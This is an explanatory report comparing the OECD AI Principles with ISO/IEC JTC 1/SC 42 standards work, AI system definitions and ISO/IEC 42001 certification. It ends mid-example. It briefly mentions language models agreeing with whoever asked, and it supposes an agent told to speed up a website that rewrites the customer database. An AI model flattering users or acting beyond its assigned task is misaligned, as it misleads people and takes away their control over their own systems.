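# The OECD AI Principles and international technical standards for AI

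## How are the OECD AI Principles connected to the bodies that write technical standards?

The OECD AI Principles are a non-binding agreement between governments on what trustworthy artificial intelligence requires. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), through which 38 member countries compare and coordinate their policies, adopted them in May 2019, and non-member governments can also commit to them. Experts from companies, universities, public agencies and other organisations write technical standards for AI in the committees of standards bodies, and following these standards is voluntary. In the Principles, the OECD asks governments to promote such standards. The OECD is also a formal, non-voting participant in the main international committee for AI standards, which has been turning an OECD report into a standard since 2025.

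### The Principles and their clause on standards

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is the legal text behind the Principles. An expert group of more than 50 people from government, industry, civil society, trade unions, the technical community and academia met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to work out its substance. An OECD committee drafted the text from the group's work, and the OECD Council adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May 2019. The following month, G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the Recommendation.

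The Council has revised the text twice. On 8 November 2023 it changed the definition of an "AI system", partly to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI. On 3 May 2024 it added passages on disinformation, misuse, environmental sustainability and the ability to override or shut down a system that behaves in unwanted ways. By then 47 governments, which the OECD calls Adherents, had committed themselves to the Principles, according to *OECD Updates AI Principles* (2024) by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

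Five principles apply to everyone involved with AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, as the aims that AI should serve
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with fairness and privacy named among them
- transparency and explainability, so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and can challenge its output
- robustness, security and safety, from a system's design to its retirement
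- accountability of those who build and run AI systems for how the systems work

The Principles also include five recommendations to governments, on research investment, the wider AI ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. They are set out in an OECD Recommendation, which is a political commitment without legal force, though the OECD expects Adherents to do their best to carry it out.

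The OECD describes the Recommendation as the first "intergovernmental standard" on AI, meaning a norm that governments have agreed among themselves. A technical standard is a voluntary document from a standards body that sets out terms, methods, guidance or requirements, often in enough detail for an auditor to check an organisation against it. The Principles are not a technical standard. An auditor could not certify that an organisation meets "accountability" as the OECD words it, because the text does not include a test for it.

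The OECD refers directly to technical standards in recommendation 2.5(c), on international co-operation, where it says governments should promote "multi-stakeholder, consensus-driven global technical standards for interoperable and trustworthy AI". "Multi-stakeholder" means that business, civil society, labour and researchers take part alongside public authorities. "Consensus-driven" calls for broad agreement, not just a bare majority. "Global" discourages a separate set of standards for each country, and "interoperable" reflects the hope that systems and rules from different places will work together. The OECD names no standards body in the clause and does not ask governments to write standards into law or make companies follow them.

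This clause appears to date from the original 2019 Recommendation. Informa Connect's mid-2019 summary listed "global technical standards for interoperable and trustworthy AI" among the Recommendation's aims, and the OECD's account of the 2023 and 2024 revisions mentions no change to the clause. The summary is a paraphrase and omits the words "multi-stakeholder, consensus-driven", but they probably date from 2019 too.

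### How SC 42 writes a standard

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) most closely matches the OECD's description. It is a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as BSI in the United Kingdom and ANSI in the United States. In *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach*, SC 42's chair, Diab (2024), sums up the system as "one country one vote".

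National standards bodies cast the votes in the committee whose work governments agreed to promote under recommendation 2.5(c). A national body need not be part of the government. ANSI, for example, is a private non-profit organisation. Governments can send officials to their national body, fund participation or cite the finished standards, but the ISO/IEC rules require the national body to take account of "all relevant interests at their national level".

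JTC 1, the parent committee for information technology, voted to create SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017. The new committee first met in Beijing in April 2018, and one of its first acts was to ask ISO's technical management board to remove the exclusion of "societal concerns" from its founding terms (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The board agreed that year, and a year later SC 42 approved its first project on ethics. The Principles cover fairness and human rights, which would have been awkward subjects for a committee barred from societal questions.

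SC 42's formal scope is AI standardisation and guidance to other ISO and IEC committees that deal with AI applications. It has working groups on foundations and vocabulary, data, trustworthiness, use cases, and computational methods, and it shares others with committees on subjects such as health, functional safety and financial services. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the committee had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way by September 2025. It had 49 national bodies as voting members, 26 as observers, and more than 800 individual experts.

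The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), a rulebook shared by the two organizations, sets out how an idea becomes a standard. In the table below, "voting members" are the national bodies that have joined the committee as full participants.

| Stage | Document | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the voting members that cast a vote approve, and at least five of them commit experts |
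| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in a working group agree on a text |
| Committee | Committee draft | Members comment for at least eight weeks, and the chair judges whether they have reached consensus |
| Enquiry | Draft International Standard | All national bodies may vote during a 12-week ballot; two-thirds of the voting members' votes must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
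| Approval | Final draft | National bodies vote on the final text; the committee can skip this stage if the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical change |
| Publication | International Standard | ISO and IEC publish the document |

Abstentions do not count, and neither does a vote against an enquiry draft if it gives no technical reasons. The process is slow compared with AI development. In October 2020, SC 42 approved the project for ISO/IEC 42001, its standard on how organisations manage AI, and the standard came out in December 2023.

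Several bodies besides SC 42 work on AI standards. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, writes its own, including some on ethics in system design. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, produces technical recommendations that touch on AI in networks and services. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a European committee, prepares standards to support the EU's AI Act and develops some documents jointly with SC 42.

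### The OECD's liaison with SC 42

The OECD takes part in SC 42 as a Category A liaison organisation. Under the 2026 ISO/IEC rules, this status gives it access to the committee's documents and invitations to its meetings. The OECD may nominate experts to working groups, and they may lead projects. The committee has to treat the OECD's comments the same way as a national body's, and it should seek the OECD's backing for any document that interests the OECD. The OECD can also propose new standards, but it cannot vote at any stage.

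Under the rules, an expert whom a Category A organisation nominates to a working group acts in a personal capacity, not as its official representative. An OECD nominee who helped to draft a definition would therefore not commit the OECD to it.

The OECD holds Category A status with ISO and IEC. Intergovernmental organisations that only want to follow the work can take Category B status instead, which lets them read documents and observe meetings but not propose projects. The OECD's Category A status therefore suggests that it intends to contribute, though the status alone does not show that it has done so.

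The OECD must have obtained the status between SC 42's first meeting in April 2018 and the end of 2020, but the exact date is unclear. An archived copy of ISO's committee page from December 2020 already lists the OECD among eight organisations in Category A. ISO/IEC JTC 1's meeting history gives dates for several other liaisons, such as Consumers International in April 2019 and the Partnership on AI in October 2019, but not for the OECD's.

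The OECD is still a Category A liaison of SC 42. Category A now has 26 organisations on ISO's list, more than it had in 2020, and they include the IEEE and the ITU. Three others are in Category C, which admits an organisation to a single working group. In September 2025, SC 42 put its total at more than 85 liaisons, including those with other ISO and IEC committees.

There is little public evidence of what the OECD did with the liaison in its first years. The OECD gave a keynote speech at SC 42's plenary meeting in April and May 2021, but the European Commission, UNESCO and the World Trade Organization gave keynotes at other plenaries. Some people work with both the OECD and SC 42. For example, a speaker biography in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions* describes the chair of Australia's SC 42 committee as also an OECD.AI expert on AI risk, accountability and incidents. The OECD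 also received *Comments on OECD Framework to Classify AI Systems* (2022), a submission that compared the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems with SC 42's work.

These contacts show that the OECD has access to the bodies that write standards, but they do not establish influence, because none of them ties a passage in a published ISO/IEC standard to something the OECD wrote or said. Such influence may still exist. SC 42 keeps its working documents behind a login, so outsiders cannot read any comments the OECD may have sent on a draft or see what the editors did with them.

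In February 2025 the OECD published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which lists the facts that a report of harm caused by an AI system should contain. Work on it began in 2023 in an expert group of the Global Partnership on AI, an association of governments that joined with the OECD in 2024. The group had more than 60 members, and its co-chairs came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the European Commission and the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. The partnership's 44 countries approved the framework by consensus, according to the proposal text in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*.

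That spring the OECD presented the framework to SC 42's plenary and asked the committee to turn it into an international standard. SC 42 agreed, and the project, ISO/IEC 25870, started in July 2025. Garris, the project's editor, gives this account in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, and SC 42's business plan also credits the OECD with proposing a project. This is the clearest documented case of OECD work shaping what SC 42 does.

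It also shows how a policy text changes inside a standards committee. The OECD framework had 29 data elements at its core. The working draft that Garris describes has 36, in five groups, and the editors aim to keep it backward compatible, so that a report built on the OECD's list would still fit. They replaced the OECD's structure with the one that ISO requires, took the definition of an incident from ISO/IEC vocabulary and tied the text to SC 42's existing standards on risk, management and impact assessment. They also narrowed the title from a "common reporting framework" to "data elements for reporting AI system incidents". The draft leaves regulators to decide which incidents an organisation must report, who should report them and to whom. The original proposal had already included that flexibility for countries.

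ISO's project page lists the standard as a working draft, with a target publication date of October 2027. The draft still has to go through the committee, enquiry and approval stages. At each stage the OECD may comment, but national bodies vote and can change or reject what it proposed.

### Does SC 42 fit the OECD's description?

Critics doubt that committees like SC 42 produce the kind of standards that the OECD asked governments to promote in recommendation 2.5(c). Their main complaint is that industry dominates. ISO and IEC do not pay experts, so an employer usually has to cover their time and travel. SC 42 has met in Beijing, Tokyo, Berlin, Seoul and Delhi, among other places, and its 61 active projects regularly generate drafts and comment rounds. A consumer group with two people working on technology policy can follow only one or two documents and may miss important ones, while a large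 technology company can assign staff to follow the projects for years.

The membership of the American committee that feeds into SC 42 gives some support to the complaint. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists IBM, Intel, Lockheed Martin, Microsoft and Nvidia among the participants. It also lists Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider, so not all the participants are companies that sell AI. The list shows which kinds of organisation find participation worth the cost, but not who drafts the text or wins the arguments.

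Price is a further obstacle, because it is hard to call a standard fully multi-stakeholder when some of the people it affects must pay to read it. ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, so a trade union or journalist who wants to know what a certified company has promised must first buy the document. The Principles are free for anyone to read and copy.

SC 42's leadership accepts part of this. Its 2024 business plan named involving consumer and societal interests as a challenge, and in 2025 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reported progress while warning that stakeholder diversity is not a one-time issue. Its first item of evidence was the incident-reporting project that the OECD proposed, and its second was a 15% rise in participating countries, a third of which are developing nations. More countries make the committee more global, which the OECD also asked for, but they do not by themselves bring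 in consumers or workers, and the OECD, as an organisation of governments, is a poor substitute for either.

Only two of the 26 organisations on the liaison list, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation, exist to represent consumers or workers. Most of the others are industry alliances, technical associations and public institutions. Defenders of the system can point out that both groups were on the list by 2020 and hold Category A status, with the same rights as the OECD. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which works on civil liberties, is in Category C. It can help to draft in one working group, but it cannot propose a standard, and it may attend the committee's own meetings only as an invited observer.

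People with no formal status also have some ways to take part. SC 42 runs a free workshop series, normally twice a year, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 credits it with prompting several new projects. The series' future is uncertain, since SC 42 did not know in September 2025 whether ISO, IEC or both would continue to produce it. BSI put the proposal for ISO/IEC 25870 online with a comment form, so members of the British public could object before the project began. In April 2023, SC 42 backed a request to make ISO/IEC 22989, its standard on AI concepts and terminology, available free of charge. Free access to the terminology helps outsiders follow a debate, but it is less useful for checking an organisation's conduct, because the requirements that auditors use are in other documents, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO sells.

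How damaging these problems are depends on what the OECD meant by "multi-stakeholder". Its own procedure in 2018 and 2019 is a fair guide. Civil society and trade unions had seats in the expert group, and then governments alone adopted the text. SC 42 works in a similar way, with a wide range of contributors but votes only for national delegations, so it is multi-stakeholder in this modest sense. If the word means that different interests have comparable weight in the drafting, the OECD's expert group probably came closer than SC 42 does, because the OECD chose its members for balance, while SC 42 relies on whoever can afford to attend.

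"Consensus-driven" is easier to check because ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached by a process that tries to reconcile conflicting arguments. It need not be unanimous. Open disagreement seems uncommon at plenary level. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34 numbered decisions, with unanimity as the default and only the exceptions noted by the secretariat. But many plenary decisions set up projects and groups, and the harder arguments over wording tend to come earlier, in the comment rounds.

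The ISO/IEC rules leave the committee's leadership to decide, case by case, which interests are "concerned" under this definition and whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but it does not have to succeed, and the objector can then only appeal. Liaison organisations such as Consumers International and the OECD are in a weaker position. If either declined to support a draft, the committee would not have to presume that the refusal was sustained opposition, and the text could go to a ballot in which neither has a vote.

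## Do the OECD and ISO/IEC mean the same thing by "AI system"?

The OECD and ISO/IEC mean largely the same thing by "AI system". Almost any product that meets the OECD's definition also meets ISO/IEC's, and a modern chatbot or image generator meets both. But the definitions differ on whether people must have set the system's objectives and whether the system must infer anything. The two bodies also use "autonomy" to mean quite different things, which can mislead readers who assume it has the same meaning in both texts.

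The OECD defines "AI system" in the Recommendation itself. SC 42 defines it in a separate vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989 (*Information technology*, 2022). Other SC 42 standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, rely on this vocabulary.

### Three definitions compared

The table compares the OECD's 2019 wording, clause 3.1.4 of ISO/IEC 22989 (including its notes), and the wording the OECD has used since 2023.

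| Element | OECD, 2019 | ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | OECD, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | "machine-based system" | "engineered system" | "machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Route to the output | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
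| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | Not mentioned | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Independence from people | "varying levels of autonomy" | "varying levels of automation" (in a note) | Systems vary in their "levels of autonomy" |
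| Change after release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" |

ISO/IEC's definition is closer to the OECD's 2019 text than to the current one. The phrase about human-defined objectives is identical, and SC 42's note on automation differs by one word from a sentence in the 2019 text. SC 42 may have started from the OECD's definition, since it knew the OECD's work well enough to write an annex on the OECD's AI life cycle. But ISO/IEC does not credit the OECD for the definition. The entries for "model", "inference" and "life cycle" each cite an older standard as their source, while the entry for "AI system" cites none.

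SC 42 listed "content" among the outputs of an AI system in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The OECD added the word in November 2023, with generative AI in mind. It does not mention ISO/IEC's list in its account of the change, and the earlier date does not prove that the OECD took the word from that list.

The OECD also explained most of its other 2023 changes. It wanted to clarify that a system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and to underline the role of input, which people or machines may supply. It replaced "real" with "physical" for clarity and to match other international processes, which it does not name. It added adaptiveness because some systems keep evolving after design and deployment. SC 42 covers the same behaviour under a separate term, "continuous learning", meaning incremental training while a system is in operation.

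The OECD's list has no separate reason for "infers", although that word probably does most to change which systems the definition covers.

### What "infers" adds

ISO/IEC 22989 does not require an AI system to infer, so its definition is very wide. An accounting program that flags every invoice more than 30 days overdue is an engineered system that generates recommendations for an objective people defined, so on a literal reading of the standard it is an AI system. The OECD's 2019 text had the same problem. ISO/IEC adds in a note that an AI system "can use" AI techniques to develop a model, but this does not exclude a system that uses none. The OECD's current definition requires a system to infer how to generate its output, and a program that only applies its author's 30-day rule arguably does not.

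*Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system* (OECD, 2024) cites ISO/IEC 22989 on two terms, "model" and "inference". In the standard, a model is a physical, mathematical or other logical representation of something, such as a process or a body of data. Inference is "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises", and the premises can include rules, models and raw data. Engineers mostly use "inference" to mean running a finished model on an input to get an output.

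The OECD memorandum uses "infer" more broadly than engineers usually do. Inferring how to generate outputs also includes the building phase, in which developers derive a model from data. A spam filter would therefore infer both during training, when an algorithm learns to recognize junk mail from thousands of sorted emails, and whenever a new email arrives. On this reading, the filter meets the definition even if it learns nothing after its release.

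The OECD did not mean to exclude simple systems. One of the memorandum's examples is a driving system with a hand-written rule to stop at red lights. Its objective, such as obeying the law or avoiding accidents, is implicit in the rule. The OECD also accepts that people who apply the definition may need to narrow it with extra criteria for a particular purpose. The invoice program is therefore a borderline case. A regulator who wanted to exclude it could point to the word "infers" in the OECD's definition, but ISO/IEC's has no comparable word.

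### A large language model under both definitions

A large language model is a useful test because nobody writes down everything it should do. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, then usually train it further to produce answers that people rate highly. People chose both goals, but the model also picks up tendencies that nobody specified, such as matching the tone of a question or agreeing with whoever asked it.

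Strictly speaking, the model is only a component, and the AI system is the product that a company builds around it, such as a chatbot. The chatbot meets the OECD's 2023 definition. It runs on machines, it infers a reply from the user's prompt, and the reply is content that can influence a virtual environment. The definition allows a system's objectives to be implicit, and the OECD's memorandum gives large language models as an example of systems whose objectives are implicit in their training data. If the developer leaves the model unchanged after release, the chatbot has little or no adaptiveness, but it still meets the definition, which says only that systems vary in this respect.

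The 2019 text was a worse fit because it limited outputs to predictions, recommendations and decisions, so a poem from a chatbot had to count as a prediction. That is defensible, since the model predicts one piece of text after another, but few readers would call a poem a prediction.

Whether the chatbot counts as an AI system under ISO/IEC 22989 depends on how much the "human-defined objectives" must cover. It qualifies if people only need to have set the training goals and decided the product's purpose. If people must have defined every objective that shapes the output, the chatbot does not qualify, and neither would many other systems that learn from data.

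SC 42 evidently takes the broader view. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a draft amendment on generative AI, defines a generative AI system as an AI system whose techniques and models aim to generate new content. It refers readers to the 2022 definition of "AI system".

Both definitions lead to the same conclusion about the chatbot, but ISO/IEC's leaves more room for argument. A developer might claim that a harmful reply served no objective that anyone had defined. That claim would not affect whether the chatbot is an AI system under the OECD's wording, but under ISO/IEC's, someone would first have to identify the human-defined objective the chatbot was working towards.

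### Two meanings of "autonomy"

ISO/IEC reserves "autonomy" for a system "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system constrained by such intervention, control or oversight is "heteronomous". An "automated" system works without human intervention under specified conditions.

The OECD would say that a taxi that carries passengers all day without a driver has a high level of autonomy. In ISO/IEC's terms, the taxi is automated but not autonomous, because it cannot, on its own, leave the city where it is permitted to drive or switch to delivering parcels. SC 42 follows this usage in its standard, where the section on such cars is headed "Automated vehicles".

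The OECD treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The memorandum describes it as the extent to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated a task to it. A spelling checker has a little autonomy and the taxi has a lot. ISO/IEC's nearest term is "automation", which also comes in levels, but the OECD's term differs by including learning as well as acting.

ISO/IEC's narrow meaning of "autonomy" usefully singles out systems that could change their own purpose, which are among the most worrying. It is harder to apply to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with many steps. ISO/IEC defines an AI agent as an "automated" entity that takes actions to achieve its goals. If a company asks an agent to speed up its website and the agent decides to rewrite the customer database, the definition of autonomy does not settle whether this is a new goal or a step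 towards the old one. The OECD's scale avoids this problem, but it has no point at which a system becomes autonomous.

A supplier could truthfully say that its product has no autonomy in ISO/IEC's sense. A government official who knows the word from the OECD Principles would probably think this means a person approves each step, which may be false.

### Two life cycles

The phases of an AI system's life matter for the Principles because the OECD addresses many of its expectations to "AI actors", which it defines as those who play an active role in these phases. The table matches the phases by name.

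| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Part of "design, data and models" | Plan and design |
| Design and development | Part of "design, data and models" | Plan and design; collect and process data; build models or adapt existing ones |
| Verification and validation | Verification and validation | Test, evaluate, verify and validate |
| Deployment | Deployment | Make available for use or deploy |
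| Operation and monitoring | Operation and monitoring | Operate and monitor |
| Continuous validation | No separate phase | No separate phase |
| Re-evaluation | No separate phase | No separate phase |
| Retirement | A decision during operation, not a phase | Retire or decommission |

Annex A of ISO/IEC 22989 maps SC 42's life cycle to the OECD's, and it may pair some phases differently from the table. The annex directly links part of a published SC 42 standard to an OECD text, but it is "informative", meaning that it explains and sets no requirements. SC 42 also kept its own stages instead of adopting the OECD's.

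SC 42 published the annex in July 2022, so the OECD life cycle in it must be the one from 2019. That version had four phases, the first of which combined planning, data collection and model building. It still appears in training material such as *Risk Management and the Lifecycle of AI*, a course from the software vendor Securiti.

In 2024 the OECD replaced the four phases with seven. It separated data work from model building and recognised that developers often adapt an existing model instead of building a new one. A company that only adapts another firm's language model to answer legal questions is now clearly an AI actor.

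The OECD also made retirement a phase of the AI system lifecycle. In 2019 it had said only that the decision to retire a system could be made at any point during operation. The OECD does not explain this change separately, but the change is consistent with the passage on shutting systems down that the Council added in the same revision. A contractor who shuts down a hospital's old diagnostic system now has an active role in a listed phase.

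ISO/IEC 22989 included retirement from the start. Its general definition of a life cycle, taken from a 2015 systems engineering standard, runs "from conception through retirement". The OECD's list has therefore moved closer to ISO/IEC's, though the OECD does not say it was following the standard. Annex A still matches ISO/IEC's stages to the list that the OECD has replaced.

The main remaining difference is in the stages after release. ISO/IEC has separate stages for continuous validation and re-evaluation, while the OECD has only "operate and monitor", although it notes that the phases often repeat and need not come in order. ISO/IEC's list is more helpful for a system that keeps learning in use, because it makes clear to the operator that test results from before release may no longer hold.

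### Pending changes to the ISO/IEC vocabulary

ISO/IEC 22989 is still in its first edition. The French version, ISO/IEC's *Technologies de l'information* (2022), is labelled "Document horizontal" on its cover. ISO and IEC use this label for documents that matter to many committees, which helps keep terms consistent across their standards. A December 2025 correction to the French version fixed only translation errors.

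The draft amendment on generative AI does not change the definition of "AI system", which is on page 1 of the standard. The earliest change is on page 6. The draft adds terms such as "foundation model", "large language model", "prompt" and "token", and briefly describes AI alignment as the effort to keep AI systems in line with human values and expectations. Its enquiry ballot ran from 25 August to 17 November 2025.

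In June 2026, ISO still listed the amendment at the stage where voting has closed. The European version has a publication date of March 2027 in its catalogue entry.

SC 42 registered a second amendment to the standard on 26 October 2025, according to *Information technology*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. In June 2026 the amendment was still at the first step of the preparatory stage. Neither DIN nor ISO states its subject, so it could still change the definition of "AI system". SC 42 is also working on a second part of the standard, with terms for healthcare.

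### Two definitions in Europe

European law follows the OECD's definition of an AI system, while European standards follow ISO/IEC's. When the OECD revised its definition in 2023, Digital Watch reported in *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* that the EU's AI Act was expected to adopt the new text. The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, repeats the OECD's wording on objectives, inference, outputs and environments almost exactly. It differs slightly in saying that an AI system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", as in the OECD's 2019 text, and that it "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

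By then Europe already had a standard with the other definition. The European standards body CEN approved the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022) on 26 June 2023, "without any modification". The standard is voluntary for companies, but the standards bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye, had to make it a national standard by the end of that year and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

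The Act's definition, not the standard's, decides whether the Act applies to a product. The choice of definition makes no difference for a chatbot, but it probably does for the invoice program. The Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A company that listed its AI systems using a literal reading of the standard would include the program and do some unnecessary work.

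Confusion over "autonomy" could do more harm, because it could lead a company to think that the Act does not apply to its product. In ISO/IEC's sense, an autonomous system can change its own goal or domain of use without oversight, and hardly any product on sale is meant to do that. The Act's recitals rule out that meaning by describing autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, which is close to the OECD's meaning.

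## What does ISO/IEC 42001 contribute to following the Principles?

ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation follow the Principles mainly by requiring it to manage AI risks systematically and to keep records that an auditor can check. These requirements cover much of the accountability principle. The standard does less for fairness, transparency and safety, because the organisation decides, within the law, how fair, transparent or safe its systems have to be.

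ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so its requirements concern how an organisation runs its policies, processes and reviews, not how a given product performs. According to ISO (2023), organisations of any size that provide or use AI-based products or services can apply it. India adopted the text unchanged as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024).

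### How the management system works

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements that every certified organisation has to meet. In outline, they work as follows:

1. The organisation decides which activities the management system covers, which may be the whole company or one division. Top management adopts an AI policy that includes a commitment to meet applicable requirements, such as laws and contracts.
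2. The organisation sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then assesses how likely each risk is, where it can, and what the consequences would be for itself, for individuals and for society.
3. It carries out an impact assessment, which examines what an AI system could do to people and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. The results feed into the risk assessment.
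4. It chooses how to treat the risks. Managers approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains.
5. It carries out the plan and checks whether it works. It repeats the assessments at planned intervals and when someone proposes a significant change.
6. It audits itself, top management reviews the results, and staff correct failures and look for their causes.

For step 4, Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, which are measures for managing risk. They range from recording where data came from to dividing responsibilities with suppliers. The organisation first works out which controls it needs, then compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed any. It records the outcome in a "statement of applicability", with a reason for each control it includes or leaves out. It can leave out a control that its risk assessment shows to be unnecessary, and it can add controls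 of its own. Annex B gives advice on each control, but the organisation does not have to justify departing from that advice.

Two certified companies may therefore have quite different controls. One may give the public a way to report harm from its AI systems (control A.8.3), while the other leaves that control out and explains why.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, provides more detailed guidance on step 3 (ISO, 2025). It covers when to carry out an impact assessment, who should approve it and how to set thresholds for sensitive uses, and it includes a template and a taxonomy of harms and benefits. One annex explains how to use it with ISO/IEC 42001. Because ISO/IEC 42005 contains guidance rather than requirements, an organisation can obtain a certificate without following it.

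ISO/IEC 42005 is more useful for finding harms than for dealing with them. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* compares a draft of the guidance with NIST's own AI risk framework, and all four of its entries on managing risks are blank. The published guidance does have a short section on measures to address harms and benefits, but decisions about how to treat risks belong to the wider management system.

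### What an auditor checks

An organisation can use ISO/IEC 42001 without any outside check, but certification requires an audit by an independent body. The auditors look for evidence that the organisation has the required processes and carries them out, including risk and impact assessments, the statement of applicability, monitoring results, internal audit reports and records of corrective action.

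ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets rules for certification bodies. An auditor needs at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training. The audit team as a whole must know every control in Annex A and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. Until the end of 2027, experience of information security audits can replace some of the AI audit experience a team leader needs, presumably because few people have audited AI management yet.

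A certification body may not advise its client on AI management or carry out the client's internal audits, because it would then be judging its own work. But these rules appeared only in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so any certificate issued in between predates them.

Auditors do not always see the AI system's code or data, because a client can withhold confidential material. The certification body then decides whether it can still audit the management system adequately. If it cannot, the audit has to wait until the client grants access.

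The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability used in the audit. It must also state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. For example, a company may not put an ISO/IEC 42001 mark on its chatbot based on this certificate alone.

### The five principles and the standard's clauses

Neither the OECD nor ISO appears to have published an official crosswalk between the Principles and ISO/IEC 42001. The OECD's policy database entry on the standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system (ISO/IEC 42001)* (2026), describes it without matching it to the Principles. None of the 29 entries in the standard's bibliography is from the OECD. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists one comparison of NIST's framework with the OECD Recommendation and another with ISO/IEC 42001, so a reader can connect the Principles to the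 standard only indirectly, through that framework.

The table below unofficially compares the two texts. It separates the clauses that every certified organisation must follow from the Annex A controls, which an organisation can leave out if it gives a reason.

| Principle | Compulsory clauses | Annex A controls | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | 6.1.4 and 8.4 (impact assessment) | A.5.5 (effects on society) | Whether to pursue social benefits |
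| 1.2 Rule of law, human rights, fairness and privacy | 4.2 and 5.2 (applicable requirements); 6.1.4 and 8.4 | A.5.4 (effects on individuals); A.7.2–A.7.4 (data); A.9.3 (objectives for responsible use) | What counts as fair, within the law |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | 7.4 (communication) | A.6.2.7 (technical documentation); A.8.2 and A.8.5 (information for users and others) | How much to explain, and to whom |
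| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | 6.1.2 and 8.2 (risk assessment); 9.1 (monitoring) | A.6.2.4–A.6.2.6 (testing, deployment, operation) | Which error rates are acceptable |
| 1.5(a) Accountability | 5.1 and 5.3 (leadership and responsibilities) | A.3.2 (roles); A.10.2 (responsibilities shared with others) | Who answers for which system |
| 1.5(b) Traceability | 7.5 (documents and records) | A.6.2.3 (design records); A.6.2.8 (event logs); A.7.5 (origin of data) | What to log, and for how long |
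| 1.5(c) Systematic risk management | 6.1.2, 6.1.3 and 8.2–8.4 (risk and impact assessment, risk treatment) | A.5.2 (impact assessment process); A.10.3 (suppliers) | How much risk to accept |

ISO/IEC 42001 most closely matches principle 1.5(c), in which the OECD calls on those who build and run AI to manage risks systematically and continually in every phase of a system's life. Clauses 8.2 to 8.4 of the standard specifically require organisations to assess risks, treat them, assess impacts and keep records of the results, and an auditor can check each of these. The OECD is more specific about the risks themselves. It names harmful bias, labour rights and intellectual property, for example, while ISO/IEC 42001 leaves each organisation to identify the risks that matter in its case.

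Transparency is less securely covered, because nearly all the relevant provisions are in Annex A. The OECD also wants people harmed by an AI system to get information that helps them challenge its output. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent control. The closest is a channel for reporting harm, but someone can file a complaint without learning why the system produced its output.

The standard covers principle 1.1 the least. The OECD encourages everyone involved with AI to seek good outcomes, such as less inequality and a healthier environment. The standard requires an organisation to examine its systems' effects on society, but not to aim for any particular benefit. It also has no control dedicated to principle 1.4(c), on protecting the integrity of information. Annex B mentions misinformation only as one of the social effects to consider.

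ISO/IEC 42001 has no counterpart to the OECD's five recommendations to governments. A tax authority could have the way it manages its own AI systems certified, but this would have no bearing on whether the government funds AI research, helps displaced workers retrain or cooperates with other countries.

### Example: a bank's credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank certifies the management system of its consumer lending division, which uses a model to score loan applicants. Annex B notes that AI could prevent people from getting loans, so the bank's impact assessment should cover that risk. The bank names fairness as an objective and considers the model fair if it approves equal shares of the men and women who would repay their loans.

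In this invented case, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, of whom 750 men and 600 women would repay. The model approves 600 of the men and 480 of the women who would repay, and nobody else.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 750 | 600 |
| Approved | 600 | 480 |
| Approved, as a share of those who would repay | 80% | 80% |
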